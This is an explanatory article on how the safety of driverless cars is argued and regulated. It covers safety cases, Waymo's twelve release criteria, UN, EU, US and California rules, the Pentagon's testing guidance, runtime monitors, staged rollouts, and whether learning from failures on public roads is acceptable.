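No single test can show that a system has been tested enough, so developers write safety cases. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, covers safety cases for autonomous products. The developer makes claims about safety and supports each one with an argument and evidence. The standard sets no pass mark or required mileage, but it includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment.

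For example, a company might claim that its taxis can carry passengers at night in a certain city. That could depend on five further claims:

- The sensors work in the dark.
- The software can handle the city's night traffic.
- The simulator is accurate enough for night scenes.
- Remote helpers answer in time.
- The cars run the version that passed the tests.

If an assessor is 98% sure of each of five claims, the doubts can add up to 10%, so the assessor can be only about 90% sure of the overall claim. Leaving out a claim doesn't lower this figure. For example, before San Francisco's power cut, a safety case could have included good evidence that remote helpers answered quickly but omitted the claim that they could handle requests from a whole fleet at once.

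*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how test results fit into a safety case. A specific requirement has test cases that the car passes or fails. A general requirement, such as causing no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, also needs an argument that the tests cover the operational design domain. Developers can use statistics to decide which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable in that domain, but a statistical cut-off might exclude a pickup travelling backwards at an angle because so few recordings would contain one.

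A company that writes its own safety case has a reason to find it convincing. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo tries to limit this bias by assigning the writing of the case to a team that did not develop or carry out the methods it describes. Another reviewer then checks for bias, but also works inside the company.

### How Waymo approves new software

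Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, list twelve criteria for approving a release. Five concern engineering work, such as analysing hazards, protecting against hackers and dealing with known bugs. Six concern how the car is likely to drive:

- how well it avoids collisions that other road users start
- its predicted collision rate
- how often it stops needlessly or gets stranded
- whether it obeys the rules of the road
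- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries

The last criterion is monitoring after launch.

For the collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. It grades scenarios in groups, so a good result in one can offset a bad result in another. For severe injuries, it also considers how often its testers still find new dangerous scenarios. This comes closest of the twelve to measuring ISO 21448's unknown dangers.

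Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its own targets before each review. It has no formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board decides whether to release the software and on what terms, including the permitted conditions, the speed of the rollout, the maximum mileage and how to divide that mileage among cities.

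Waymo published these criteria in May 2025, three months before the update that led to the school bus recall. In December, its taxis caused gridlock in San Francisco. The criteria cover both traffic rules and stranded cars, but Waymo doesn't publish its scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed these problems or the targets were too lenient.

### What regulators require

Regulators differ in how much evidence they want before the cars go into service.

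| Rules | Evidence before launch | What deals with the untested remainder |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Audited safety management, a safety case, and virtual, track and road tests | Monitoring and reporting in service |
| European Union | Tests and documents covering the relevant traffic scenarios | Reporting in service, and a cap on numbers for most uses |
| US federal | No approval needed for the driving system | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
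| California | 50,000 test miles at each phase and a safety case | Wider reporting, and limits on where and how the cars operate |

Governments approved two versions of the UN rules in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a separate group that includes the United States, and each country in that group must put it into effect through its own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

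Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The draft UNECE regulation requires a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would require them to document each simulator's limitations.

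This approach gives assessors a great deal of discretion. In October, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific method of assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulation documents.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in automated parking. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. Manufacturers have to consider normal traffic, component failures and critical scenarios, including conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", though they can only consider rare conditions that somebody has thought of.

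The EU has also limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, reproduces the reasons for lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the approval rules in March.

An EU approval is tied to an identification number for the relevant software, so regulators must decide how to handle frequent updates. The Netherlands has suggested that UN regulators assess how a company develops, tests and changes its AI models, so that they needn't approve every new version. This would avoid long delays, but it would make regulators more dependent on the company's own tests of each update.

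American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act if it later finds a defect. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance on driverless cars, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. It will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027, so companies have no new obligations under this guidance for now.

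California's requirements are much more specific. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises rules the state adopted in April. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's utilities commission.

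The required mileage is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about nine times the human benchmark in San Francisco. A car with the same injury-crash rate as human drivers there would have a 71% chance of completing those miles without one. The mileage could reveal a very dangerous car, but the rest of the case for safety has to come from other evidence.

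### The Pentagon's advice on what tests can't cover

According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the adequacy of testing depends on whether each test is realistic enough and whether there are enough different tests. Repeating one test shows how much the system's behaviour varies, but little about how it will behave in other conditions. Weather, terrain, enemy actions and friendly forces could combine to produce billions or trillions of different conditions.

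Machine learning makes it harder to draw conclusions from a sample of these conditions, because there may be no physical model that predicts the results between test points. In the department's example, a vehicle has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass a test with an ordinary stop sign, but it might stop for any other red object. Its developers can't find this fault by reading the program, because the vehicle learned it from training data.

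In October, Japanese officials warned UN regulators that investigators may struggle to reproduce the behaviour of an end-to-end driving system or find the cause of a crash involving one. In such a system, one AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive.

The Department of Defense suggests certifying systems task by task, much as people qualify for harder work during training. The department could approve a system for the tasks it has shown it can do and withhold approval for the rest.

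This works only if users respect the limits, but soldiers often find new uses for their equipment. The department's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A taxi company can keep its cars off freeways, but a commander under attack might use an autonomous system for a task that nobody has certified it for.

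### Measures that make up for missing tests

Developers can keep a system out of conditions they haven't shown it can handle. California's rules also let emergency officials close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. These limits fail if nobody recognises the danger in time, as happened with Waymo's flood restrictions. A taxi can also reach an accident before officials have closed the street.

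Developers can also release new software or expand to new places in stages. Suppose an update causes one crash every 100,000 miles on average. A first stage of 20,000 miles would have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, but a further 200,000 miles would have an 86% chance. The small first stage limits harm because the vehicles drive few miles, but so few miles also provide little evidence about whether the update is safe.

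Some faults won't appear in the early stages, even if a company monitors carefully. For example, a fault in handling school buses may go unnoticed in an update released in July, when few are running. Other faults appear only once a fleet is large, such as the backlog of requests for remote help in San Francisco.

A runtime monitor checks the main software's behaviour while the car is driving and takes over if the software is about to break a safety rule. For example, a monitor might brake when the distance to an object is close to the car's stopping distance, *v*² ÷ 2*a*. At a speed (*v*) of 15 metres per second and a deceleration (*a*) of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 16 metres. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly even if they can't test everything the main software might do.

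The rule would not have kept Waymo's taxis out of closed freeway lanes, because an empty lane contains nothing to hit. The Department of Defense warns that it is difficult to define all the boundaries of safe behaviour and check them in real time. It also suggests that some monitors could use machine learning to detect unusual behaviour, but such a monitor might have the same kind of hidden faults as the system it supervises.

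When a car can't continue safely, it may perform what the EU calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop. But it is difficult to decide where stopping is safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine may make the situation worse. Moving to a safer place can also cause harm, as it did in the Cruise crash. British officials told the UN group in September that its rules still left open questions about the risk of stopping and what a car must do afterwards.

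Remote helpers can provide judgement that the software lacks. The EU rules allow them to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes or to request a safe stop, but not to drive the car. California requires a permit for remote drivers and an ordinary driving licence for remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

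But a licensed helper can still give the wrong answer, as one did about the school bus in Austin. A car also might not request help if its software assigns high confidence to a wrong conclusion. In October, Britain suggested that the UN consider rules for what a car must do when expected remote help doesn't arrive.

Incident reports can help a company correct a fault before it causes more harm, if somebody recognises the early signs. California now wants data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of ordinary driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly indicate which was the crash about 88% of the time. That measure wouldn't flag a taxi driving past a stopped school bus on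 an otherwise empty road.

### Is it acceptable to learn from failures on public roads?

Even with all these measures, some faults may first appear on public roads. The strongest reason to accept this is that delaying launch can also cause injuries. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's taxis had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have, or 3.1 fewer per million miles. At that rate, if people had to drive the fleet's 4 million miles a week themselves for a year, there would be about 640 more injury crashes. Extra testing during that year might still miss faults nobody had thought of. Favarò and colleagues therefore use driving after launch to check their predictions, and limit the mileage in case those predictions are wrong.

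The strongest objection is that this calculation relies on a safety record that nobody had when the cars first went into service. Uber could have promised similar benefits before the crash in Tempe. The people around a driverless car haven't agreed to take part in a trial, and the company profits from an early launch while strangers bear some of the risk. In a drug trial, patients consent and an independent board can recommend stopping it if the treatment appears harmful. Many of the failures involved ordinary things, such as school buses, lane closures and police officers, that developers could have tested for more thoroughly before launch.

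The benefits of a whole fleet don't justify every risk a company takes with it. Waymo's safety record comes mostly from surface streets, so delaying freeway driving until the company has better evidence gives up much less of the safety benefit than taking every car off the road. A company that wants to learn from failures in work zones has to justify the risk of those failures, especially after its first repair has failed.
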